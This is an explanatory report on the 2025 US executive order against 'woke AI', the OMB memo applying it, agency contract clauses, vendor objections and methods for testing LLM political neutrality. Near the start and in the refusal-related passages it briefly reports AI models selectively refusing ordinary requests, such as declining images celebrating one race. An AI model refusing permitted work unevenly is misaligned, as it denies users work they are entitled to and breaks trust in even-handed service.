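# The 2025 "Preventing Woke AI" order: how it was carried out, challenged and received

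## What the order requires and what agencies were told to do

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. "Woke" is a word, now mostly disparaging, for progressive views on race, sex and gender. The order governs how US federal agencies buy large language models (LLMs), the AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Agencies may buy only LLMs that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order.

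In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), Trump called "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) an "existential threat to reliable AI". He counted as DEI the distortion of facts about race or sex, the manipulation of how models represent them, and concepts such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. He gave three examples without naming any company. One model had changed the race or sex of Vikings, the Founding Fathers and the Pope when users requested pictures of them. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for people of other races. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" another person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

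Trump confined the order to government purchases. He wrote that the federal government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the ..." but, as a buyer, has an obligation not to pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. The order therefore imposes obligations only on companies that supply models to federal agencies, through conditions in their contracts. Whether the Constitution permits those conditions is a separate question.

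### The two principles

Truth-seeking means LLMs "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must also "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory".

Ideological neutrality requires LLMs to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers also may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

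Under that exception, a model may write a fierce speech for or against gun control if a user requests one, because the user prompted the partisanship. "Readily accessible" covers cases where the developer has built in a judgment but the user can easily find out about it. Trump instructed OMB to let vendors meet this transparency requirement by disclosing the model's system prompt (standing instructions that a developer or deployer gives a model before the user types anything), its specifications, its evaluations or other relevant documents. On a plain reading, a developer could instruct its model to lean one way on a contested question and still satisfy the rule for developers by disclosing the instruction.

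It is less clear how far disclosure protects a vendor. Disclosure does not excuse a breach of truth-seeking, because an answer can be false even if the developer was open about arranging it. The rule for models has no exception for disclosure either, so an agency could argue that a model with a published partisan slant is still not a neutral tool. The ban on developers covers only intentional slant, so it excludes a slant that a model picked up unintentionally from its training data. A factual error breaches truth-seeking whatever the developer intended. Trump left OMB room to soften these requirements, since its guidance had to account for technical limitations, "avoid over-prescription" and give vendors latitude in how they comply.

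### The OMB memo and its dates

OMB had until November 20, 2025, 120 days after Trump signed the order, to issue that guidance. It held listening sessions with industry, as Government Executive reported in *White House instructs agencies to stop using ‘biased’ AI*. OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), issued the guidance on December 11, three weeks late, as Memorandum M-26-04 (the OMB memo), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. It expires on December 11, 2027, unless the director decides otherwise.

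OMB does not appear to have changed the memo since. In July 2026, the White House list of OMB memoranda still included M-26-04 and no later memo that amends or replaces it. The Department of Energy's letter *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) came two months after the March deadline. On October 20, 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance was mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

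On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in new official documents. The law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that this change does not alter earlier presidential actions or existing contracts. A solicitation for "SI" can therefore still fall under the OMB memo.

### Applying the memo to a purchase

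The memo applies to any LLM that an agency procures, regardless of how the agency plans to deploy or modify it. Agencies must also request information about LLMs inside larger software products. The memo exempts national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It also exempts AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration, when the use is neither directed by the contract nor needed to fulfill it. Agencies do not have to apply the memo to models they acquire under a free, open-source license, but they should check those models against the principles before using them.

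Agencies have more leeway with image and voice generators, for which they need only draw on the memo's documentation rules "where practicable". The law firm Crowell & Moring found this notable because Trump had complained specifically about altered pictures (*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, 2025).

For a covered purchase, the solicitation must request four things:

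- an acceptable use policy, in which the developer sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses;
- a model, system or data card, a summary document that often describes the training process, known risks and benchmark scores;
- resources for end users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
- a way for end users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

Crowell & Moring pointed out that many developers already publish at least some of this. The officer then decides whether the planned use calls for more. An agency may ask how the model was trained (including steps that affect factual accuracy), what content its filters block, whether any of it was developed outside the United States and whether it was changed to satisfy another government's regulations. It may request the methods and results of the vendor's bias evaluations, and details of tools that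 let the agency add its own instructions or make the model cite sources. A vendor that did not develop the model may also have to disclose what it added. Vought told agencies to keep such requests directly relevant to the principles and, where practicable, not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. What is relevant depends on how the tool will be used. He noted that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

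System prompts appear only among these optional requests, even though Trump's order lists them first as something vendors can disclose to comply. An agency that requests only the minimum may never see them, and Vought does not state in the memo that disclosure alone amounts to compliance. A vendor that wants to rely on disclosure would be wise to volunteer its system prompt.

In the contract, the officer should mark the relevant requirements as material, meaning important enough that a breach can justify withholding payment or ending the contract. Agencies should add the same requirements to existing LLM contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before exercising an option to extend the contract. Each agency's policies must give its users a process to report outputs that violate the principles, in addition to the vendor's feedback channel.

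### An example: a public chatbot bought through a reseller

Suppose a benefits agency buys a chatbot for its public website from a reseller that has added its own instructions and filters to another company's model. The memo applies because the agency is paying for an LLM, the website is not a national security system, and the chatbot is the purpose of the contract.

| Information | Agency's position | Reseller's likely position |
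|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy, model card, user guides | Must request | Can pass on what the developer provides |
| Feedback channel | Must request | Can set up its own |
| The reseller's own system prompt, filters and fine-tuning | May request | Has these to hand |
| The developer's system prompt and filters | May request | Depends on the developer |
| Bias evaluations | May request | Can test the finished chatbot, but needs the developer for earlier results |
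| Training abroad, or changes made for foreign regulators | May request | Often cannot answer alone |

The right-hand column is a judgment about ordinary reseller arrangements. Vought wrote only that the information available will depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate through the reseller. He also noted that agencies may need additional documents for public-facing LLMs, so this agency has good reason to request more than the minimum.

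The memo has no rule for cases where a reseller cannot get the necessary information from the developer. The agency "must obtain sufficient information" to determine whether the model complies, yet it should consider the reseller's position when deciding how to apply the requirements. The agency might accept the developer's public documents, approach the developer directly or buy from a seller closer to it. Crowell & Moring advised vendors to review their reseller agreements and include flowdown clauses, which oblige subcontractors to meet the same terms.

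### Where the memo departs from the order

Vought's OMB memo repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI". A contract that copies the memo's wording bans favoring "ideological dogmas" without naming any. The legal difference is probably small, because an OMB memo cannot amend an executive order, and any official who reads the two together will know that the president had DEI in mind.

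He also set no test and no pass mark. Agencies must decide for themselves what counts as sufficient information, and two of them could read the same model card and reach opposite conclusions. (Whether anyone can measure neutrality well enough to set a pass mark is a harder problem.)

The memo omits a required contract term on decommissioning, the removal of a model from government use after an agency ends its contract. Of the memo's omissions, this one has the most direct cost to vendors. Trump directed agency heads to include a term in new LLM contracts, so far as the law allows, that charges the vendor for decommissioning if the agency terminates for noncompliance after giving the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem. An officer who worked from the memo alone would leave this term out.

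### Too weak, or light by design?

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed the memo's aims but argued that it leaves agencies relying on vendors' own claims. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) notes that OMB set no minimum level of detail for model cards and relied on benchmark scores that vendors produce themselves. An April 2025 OMB memo on buying AI requires independent evaluation, but M-26-04 does not require it for LLMs. Elon Musk's company xAI acknowledged political bias in its model card for Grok 4, but its card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias".

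Hickok's sharper complaint is that "to the extent practicable" is "a massive loophole" for contracts already in force. Most of the large developers had sold to the government before the memo appeared. xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, at $0.42 per agency, and OpenAI's $1 contract ran until August 2026. Agencies must amend a contract before exercising an option, which limits the loophole but doesn't affect contracts that run to their end without an option being exercised. Hickok also objected that complaints go to the vendor, which then decides whether to act. That is only partly right, since agencies must set up reporting processes for their own users. But the memo does not extend those processes to the public, so a citizen using the benefits chatbot might be able to complain only to the vendor.

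Others thought a light requirement was right, or at least not a great burden. Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, said when the order came out that it "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda", as The Star reported in *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025). He read it as requiring developers only to disclose any intentional steering, which he considered "pretty light touch". The memo largely supports his reading. Crowell & Moring described it as "relatively limited" and noted that it bars no particular model. A looser rule also spares smaller vendors and resellers from producing documents they may not have. Still, Chilson's reading depends on the rule for developers and its exception. An official who relied on the words "neutral, nonpartisan tools" could demand much more, and a vendor would have little basis for objecting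 because there is no pass mark. The General Services Administration, which runs government-wide purchasing contracts, later cut most of the "unbiased AI principles" language from its own clause, according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

### What "material" could mean for a vendor

Marking a contract term as material can expose a vendor to liability under the False Claims Act, as well as loss of the contract. The Act lets the government, or a whistleblower suing on its behalf, pursue a company that knowingly submits false claims for payment. The government must generally prove falsity, knowledge and materiality, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court accepted that an invoice can be false by implication when a company bills the government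 while concealing a serious breach of the rules. K&L Gates, in *The Expanding False Claims Act* (2026), traced a recent widening of enforcement to this theory.

If a vendor gives an agency bias-test results it knows are false and then bills the agency, falsity and knowledge are clear, and the contract's wording helps to show materiality. A vendor whose chatbot gives a slanted answer that nobody at the company foresaw faces far less legal risk, because the government would struggle to prove knowledge. The memo's materiality passage also refers to the documentation requirements, so much of a vendor's legal risk comes from its written statements. Agencies can go further, as the Department of Energy did by making compliance with the principles themselves material to eligibility and payment.

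The Court in *Escobar* called materiality a "demanding" standard. Labeling a contract term a condition of payment is evidence of materiality but not proof. If an agency pays in full while knowing of a violation, that is very strong evidence that the term is not material. Fox Rothschild, writing about separate anti-DEI clauses that carry a similar label, doubted that the label would have its intended effect unless the government also audited contractors or withheld payment. Courts had not ruled on those clauses by April 2026. *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (2025) points out that agencies knowingly accept some uncertainty in how AI models perform, which makes it hard to show that a given flaw would have stopped payment. Hickok's evidence on Grok is also relevant, because an agency that keeps paying for a model after learning of answers that breach the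 principles weakens any later claim that compliance mattered to it.

An agency can end a contract without proving fraud. Crowell & Moring listed termination, protests by rival bidders, and suspension or debarment from federal contracting among a vendor's other risks. Vought tied termination for default to cases where the vendor "refuses to take corrective action", so a vendor that promptly fixes an identified problem has a good argument against it.

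## Writing the requirement into contracts, and how vendors responded

OMB left agencies to draft their own contract terms, which differ widely. The Department of Energy made vendors responsible for how a model behaves, regardless of what its developer intended. The General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a strict clause, then dropped most of the clause's neutrality language after vendors objected. The Pentagon gave its buyers templates they can adapt.

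### The Energy Department's clause

The Department of Energy attached a clause called "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles" to its May 2026 letter. Under the clause, a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint in its default behavior". Default behavior means the answers a model gives when the user hasn't requested a particular perspective. Compliance depends on the pattern in those answers, so the clause also covers unintended slant, which Trump's rule for developers does not.

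The department's contract clause leaves out the exception in Trump's order for judgments that users can readily find out about. The clause excuses only perspectives that the user explicitly requests, so a vendor that discloses a slant still breaches it. A vendor has some basis for arguing that the department meant to keep the exception, because the definitions in the department's letter repeat it, but the clause that the vendor signs does not include it.

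The department set a looser standard for accuracy than for neutrality. A contractor must "ensure" neutral answers but warrants only that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual ones. This is odd, since facts are usually easier to check than neutrality. The two duties can also conflict. For example, a correct answer about whether vaccines cause autism disadvantages one viewpoint, and the clause has no rule for such cases.

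Contractors must test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using paired prompts where feasible. Paired prompts give a model the same request from opposing political sides so that the answers can be compared. The clause describes the test suites as "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined", which leaves it unclear who writes them. Contractors must also re-verify compliance every year, unless the department sets another interval, and correct at no extra charge any material, systematic bias the department identifies.

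If a contractor materially fails to comply, the department can send a written notice and set a period for fixing the problem. After that, it may withhold payment for the affected work, suspend some of the model's functions, record the failure in the contractor's past-performance evaluations or end the contract. The clause omits decommissioning costs, although Trump told agencies to charge vendors for them.

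The clause covers less than its wording suggests. The letter applies only where AI is a "predominant function" of the purchase, whereas the OMB memo applies to any LLM an agency procures. The letter also excludes management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run the department's national laboratories and nuclear weapons plants, so much of the department's work falls outside the clause for now. The department said that applying the policy to research was complex and promised further guidance.

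### GSA's three versions

GSA's wording affects more buyers because agencies across the government order through its contracts. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the draft GSA issued on March 6, required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure their AI systems followed both principles. GSA named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an ideological dogma, as Trump had done but OMB had not. Like the Energy Department, GSA omitted the exception for judgments that users can readily see.

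The March draft also barred an AI system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The ban went beyond the selective refusals Trump had complained about and would also have covered ordinary safety policies. GSA specified that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, so they would presumably have had to remove filters and instructions.

GSA published a second version on June 17. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, found that it was more lenient in most respects but stricter on neutrality. It dropped the ban on refusals and the reference to DEI. It also dropped the words "commercial efforts", which left contractors with an unqualified duty to "ensure" compliance. GSA listed ways a slant might enter a model, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning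 and system prompts. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft gave vendors some protection by requiring written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause.

GSA's request for comments, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), left open whether the agency would make a formal rule. On September 28 GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own purchasing regulations that it can use before making a formal rule, effective October 19. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the clause no longer included the list of principles or the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that answers factual questions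 accurately and objectively and acknowledges uncertainty. In effect, GSA kept the truth-seeking requirement with a softer standard of effort and dropped the express duty of neutrality.

It still lets the government test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use "at any time". An agency could therefore suspend a model even if the vendor had made every reasonable effort to keep it neutral.

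| | Energy, May 2026 | GSA, March draft | GSA, June draft | GSA, final clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutrality wording** | Must not "systematically favor or disfavor" any viewpoint | No manipulation in favor of dogmas "such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | No manipulation in favor of "ideological dogma" | No express duty |
| **Standard of effort** | "Ensure" neutrality; reasonable processes for accuracy | "Commercial efforts" | "Ensure" | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy |
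| **Testing** | Vendor tests and re-verifies each year | Government may test at any time and keep its benchmarks secret | Same, but government must reveal benchmarks if it penalizes a vendor for bias | Government may test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" |
| **Penalties** | Free repairs, withheld payment, suspension, termination | Suspension until fixed; reasonable decommissioning costs | Suspension until fixed; contracting officer caps decommissioning costs | Suspension at any time; decommissioning costs up to 25% of the order |

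The 25% cap applies to the task or delivery order that the agency ends for cause. For decommissioning, the vendor would owe at most $500,000 on a $2 million order and 25 cents on a $1 order. The cap therefore almost eliminates the penalty for the cheap introductory deals that AI companies have offered the government.

The final clause applies when the government buys an LLM, or a product in which an LLM is a material feature, and government data passes through it. It does not apply to a contractor's purely internal use. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA intended to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main set of standing contracts, in an update scheduled for November 6. GSA had first planned to include it in an update that spring but missed that date. The November date may also have slipped, so a schedule holder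 would need to check its own contract for the change. Contracting officers may also choose to add the clause to existing contracts.

GSA's final clause no longer has a neutrality term, but the OMB memo still requires contract terms that address both principles. An agency that orders through GSA and wants to follow the memo will probably have to add a neutrality term to its order.

### The Pentagon's templates

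On October 20, the Pentagon gave its buyers language for writing the requirement into contracts, three weeks after GSA had cut most of its own. John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, sent out three templates. As Harper described them, one lets the office that needs the model select the documents vendors must supply, another contains standard wording for the solicitation, and the third contains contract terms that a buyer can put in the statement of work. Compliance is mandatory, but Tenaglia let each part of the department tailor the wording to the purchase and its risks.

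The Pentagon and GSA thus moved in opposite directions on contract language, though the practical difference may be smaller than the wording suggests. The Pentagon's approach relies on documents, and Harper's account includes no neutrality test or pass mark. An attachment to the memo also acknowledges that companies closer to the original developer can usually provide more information, which gives resellers some leeway. The Energy Department's clause is still more demanding than the Pentagon's approach because it regulates a model's answers and requires repeated tests.

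Both approaches may apply to a single sale. Pentagon offices often order through GSA's contracts, so a vendor could be bound by both GSA's pared-back clause and a statement of work that restores the principles.

### Who can answer for a model?

Vendors objected to GSA's drafts mainly because many vendors sell or build on models they do not control. The June draft required contractors to keep improving how they detect and reduce bias. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) explained that only a model's developer can change its underlying leanings, because doing so means changing its training data or weights. The coalition argued that the draft, read literally, would oblige a reseller to maintain a special government version of each commercial model. It wrote that contractors in this position cannot "guarantee model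 neutrality" but can document their own additions, such as prompts, checks on the material a model retrieves, and samples of its output.

Contractors can't easily pass the duty to the developer either. A subcontractor hired for a government project expects to accept the government's terms, but a large AI developer sells to thousands of customers on standard terms and may not know that one of them has a federal contract. The Business Software Alliance's *Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) therefore called the supposed flowdown a "flow up". The alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked GSA to limit the clause to developers and to make the government responsible for the models it operates. Three senators, Roger Wicker, Todd Young and Ted Budd, had complained to GSA in June about the liability that prime contractors would bear for AI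 subcontractors.

*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) counted more than 75 comments on the June draft. Palantir, whose platform lets agencies use other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's system does. The company urged GSA to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the agency had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule. Microsoft also raised concerns about third-party and open models.

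Nvidia also objected, arguing that the publisher of an open model might never handle government data and so should not have duties meant to protect that data. Accepting both complaints would leave very few companies responsible for a model's leanings. If the reseller can't change those leanings and the publisher never agreed to the contract, the government has to judge the model before buying it.

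The resellers have a strong argument against having to give a guarantee, but a weaker one against bearing any responsibility. Prime contractors are routinely responsible for parts they did not make, and a reseller chooses which model to offer and can test the finished product. GSA's final wording roughly reflects that position. The reseller of the benefits chatbot described earlier could hardly train the model, but reasonable efforts might well include configuring it carefully and checking its answers. GSA also limited the flowdown to subcontractors that handle government data, and required prime contractors to use their "best efforts" in vetting them.

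Vendors objected to secret tests as well. NetChoice's *Comments for the Record Cautioning the GSA Against Onerous AI Procurement Rules* (2026), on the March draft, warned that vendors who failed would not know which standard they had missed. GSA responded in June by promising to reveal its benchmarks when it penalized a vendor for bias. That did not satisfy the Business Software Alliance, because a company can't design a product to meet a standard it learns about only after failing. The government has a reason to keep the questions secret, since a developer that knows them can train its model to pass. It could address both concerns by publishing its method and scoring rules but withholding the questions.

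The alliance claimed, less convincingly, that the June draft contradicted itself by requiring contractors to reduce bias while implying that they could not filter outputs. The neutrality principle forbids manipulation in favor of a dogma, so it allows many filters. Still, any vendor that corrects a slant has to decide what a neutral answer would be, and GSA never defined what counts as neutral.

### Relief, with reservations

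When GSA removed most of the language on the principles, Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement scholar at George Washington University, responded, "Hallelujah." She told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the changes showed how "unworkable" the requirement was, technically and contractually. She added that GSA could go only so far because Trump's order still binds it. Agencies may still request a vendor's methods for testing against the "unbiased AI principles", but the clause no longer explains that term, so vendors have to look to the order for its meaning.

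Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She feared officials could label material they disliked as ideological and then refuse to work with its supplier. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, expected the shorter clause to do much less harm. He still worried that an administration with a political agenda could broadly interpret the duty to prioritize accuracy and objectivity.

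Their concern is reasonable given the suspension power. A company may spend weeks disputing a finding of bias while its model sits unused. The company loses little revenue if the agency has paid a nominal fee for the year, but it loses more if the agency pays by usage, and AI companies have started to move their government deals to usage-based prices.

### The OneGov deals

GSA negotiates discounts for the whole government under a program called OneGov. In 2025 the major AI companies used it to offer their chatbots for a dollar or less. As those offers expired, GSA renewed or replaced them:

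- **OpenAI** agreed a new deal in September 2026 that runs through 2028 and charges by consumption, as Will reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (2026).
- **Anthropic** extended its $1 offer to October 31, according to Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*. A new agreement then gave agencies 40% off usage-based prices, as Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reported on October 27.
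- **Google** twice extended its offer of Gemini at 47 cents per agency, most recently to February 28, 2027. Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, described the price and products but no neutrality terms.
- **xAI**'s deal for Grok should run until March 2027.

No neutrality terms for any of these deals appear to be public, though the contracts or the orders agencies place under them may contain some. Under the OMB memo, any LLM order issued after December 11, 2025 should include such terms, even if the underlying OneGov deal is older. The renewals also gave GSA a chance to add them, but its public statements emphasized savings, which it put at $1.4 billion for AI tools, and continued access for federal employees.

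### The Grok complaint and the enforcement record

Critics of the administration made the best-known attempt to use the order against a particular model. In August 2025, the consumer group Public Citizen and a coalition of other organizations asked OMB to bar Grok from federal use. Grok had produced antisemitic posts on X in July, including praise of Hitler, and the groups argued that it failed Trump's own standards of truth and neutrality. OMB does not appear to have answered publicly. GSA signed its OneGov deal with xAI in September.

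The groups had a plausible case on truth-seeking, but they complained before OMB had told agencies how to apply the principles. Trump had also assigned enforcement to the agencies that sign the contracts. OMB's silence is therefore weak evidence of how an agency would treat a similar complaint now. An Energy Department official with the same evidence could demand free repairs and withhold payment if the repairs failed.

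As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an agency refusing or ending a contract because a model breached the principles. The government's dispute with Anthropic concerned the company's limits on how officials could use its models, not political slant. The lack of cases is weak evidence that vendors comply, because the Energy clause is only about seven months old and GSA's has been in effect for less than two months. Agencies also rarely announce which products they decided not to buy, so an official who rejected a model for its politics would leave little trace unless the vendor protested.

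## Testing whether a model is neutral

Neither the OMB memo nor the contract clauses explain how to score a model for neutrality. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, raised this problem early, writing in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration wanted AI free of ideological bias but had not yet offered guidance on how to define or measure it.

The tester's first decision is what "neutral" means. At least five meanings are in use, and a model can satisfy one while failing another. Suppose the subject is whether the United States should abolish the death penalty:

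| Meaning of "neutral" | What the tester checks | How a model could pass and still seem slanted |
|---|---|---|
| Equal helpfulness | Essays for and against abolition are equally good | It favors abolition when a user asks an open question |
| Equal space | An open answer covers both sides | It gives weak claims the same room as strong ones |
| Declining to take sides | The answer contains no verdict | It picks facts that point one way, or refuses to discuss the subject |
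| Matching expert evidence | Claims about deterrence or cost fit the research | It is accurate but silent on the moral arguments of one side |
| Perceived fairness | People from both parties rate the answer as fair | It repeats a mistake that both parties share |

Whether a tester counts a refusal as neutral depends on how they define neutrality. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reported that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer two political quizzes. A tester who wants models to stay out of politics would approve, but OpenAI treats an unjustified refusal to discuss politics as a type of bias.

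### When equal space conflicts with truth-seeking

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives the question "Is climate change caused by human activity?" as a hard case for any fixed rule on answering political questions. The evidence that human emissions are the main cause of recent warming is overwhelming, but Americans' views on it differ sharply by party. A model that gave doubters half of its answer would meet the equal-space standard but mislead the user about the science, which the truth-seeking principle forbids. If it answered "yes, mainly", it would be accurate, but a tester who counted left-leaning and right-leaning arguments would record the answer as one-sided.

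A neutrality test can score factual questions for accuracy and questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, for balance, but people disagree about which questions are factual. For example, economists have plenty of evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, so a model's criticism of tariffs could count as accurate or as one-sided, depending on who sorts the questions.

### The argument that nobody can meet the requirement

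Some critics think better tests would not help. In April 2026, four advocacy groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Protect Democracy Project and EPIC, argued in comments on GSA's March draft that ideological neutrality is "neither technically definable nor measurable". They relied for this claim on *Anti-Woke AI is a Technical Mirage*, an August 2025 article by Amy Winecoff and Chinmay Deshpande of CDT. They also argued that GSA contradicted itself by demanding neutrality while naming particular views as disfavored, and that no company could therefore comply with both demands.

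The contradiction matters most for testing, because a tester who looked only for DEI would pass a strongly right-leaning model. But the words "such as" make DEI only an example, and a vendor could in principle satisfy both parts by keeping every ideology out of its model's default answers. GSA dropped the reference to DEI in June, so the objection now applies mainly to Trump's order.

Fisher and colleagues argue that there is no neutral point between left and right, because moderation is itself a political position. Silence tends to favor whichever side is already stronger, and even the ideal of neutrality rests on particular values, such as tolerance. Neutrality is also technically difficult, they add, because training data and the people who rate a model's answers have biases. LLMs also produce text partly by chance, so a model that is neutral on average can still sometimes give a slanted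 answer.

They also doubt that anyone can fully verify neutrality. If it depends on consequences, those are uncertain, and if it depends on intent, nobody can directly observe what the developer intended. The problem of intent matters for the order because Trump's rule for developers covers only intentional slant. Testing a model's answers can reveal a slant but not whether the developer intended it, so an agency would need other evidence, such as system prompts or training instructions.

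The paper by Fisher and colleagues is a strong reply to the claim that measuring neutrality is hopeless. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. For a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without answering, present all reasonable views, or label its own slant. Across all its answers, a system can treat every user alike, mirror each user's politics, or disclose its leanings. The eighth approach is a market of models with different slants.

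Of these approaches, treating users alike comes closest to something an agency can test. The paper writes it as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that a model M should give about the same answer to question x whether its background information about the user is K or L. Disclosure resembles the order's exception for judgments that users can readily find out about. Mirroring would probably breach the neutrality principle, because the model would slant its answers without being asked to. A diverse market doesn't help an agency that has bought only one model.

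Fisher and colleagues tested their approach on four models. GPT-4o presented a range of reasonable views in 99.3% of its answers on political opinions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21%. But GPT-4o also labeled the answers, including its own, and when two people checked a sample, the agreement rate was only 75%. The labels are accurate enough to distinguish GPT-4o from R1, but not two models whose scores differ by a few points.

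### What the companies measured

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from angry liberal through neutral to angry conservative phrasing. OpenAI wrote the questions, and its own model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The grader checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason.

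The worst bias scores were 0.138 for the older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models' scores were about 30% lower than their predecessors'. Angry liberal questions made answers less objective than angry conservative ones did. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard did not score zero, so an agency that tolerated no measured bias would reject them.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show any sign of political bias. This figure is of little use to a buyer because, as the company acknowledged, it partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. The rate among political answers would be more useful, but OpenAI did not include it.

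A month later Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which uses paired prompts, the method that the Energy Department's clause requires where feasible. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, including requests for persuasive essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether both answers in a pair were similarly deep, engaged and well supported. By this measure Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Two competitors' models scored slightly higher than Anthropic's own, which is some reassurance against favoritism by Anthropic's grader.

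The ranking still depends on Anthropic's choices. Anthropic ran GPT-5 and Gemini without system prompts and the other models with them, and it found that system prompts can appreciably change even-handedness. It gave every topic equal weight, concentrated on US politics and graded only one reply per conversation. Anthropic also wrote that there is no agreed definition or measure of political bias.

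Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against others. Claude and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. However, graders that agree can still make the same mistakes, and these two differed partly because they defined even-handedness differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex, whereas Claude failed the pair because that answer didn't do what the user asked. The gap between the two graders was largest for Llama 4, the model with the lowest score.

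*Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, a January 2026 audit by Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, gives another reason for caution about AI graders. It found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A grader that made the same errors could report a left slant in a balanced answer and miss a far-right slant in another.

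Anthropic now runs its political even-handedness test before each model launch. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and names three outside groups that are reviewing how its models handle political conversations. Anthropic has released the test's questions and grading instructions, so a skeptical agency can rerun it with a different grader. Ruth Appel, one of the researchers who built the test (Shen, Appel and colleagues, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation V1*, 2025), also co-wrote the paper arguing that true neutrality is impossible.

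### What outsiders measured

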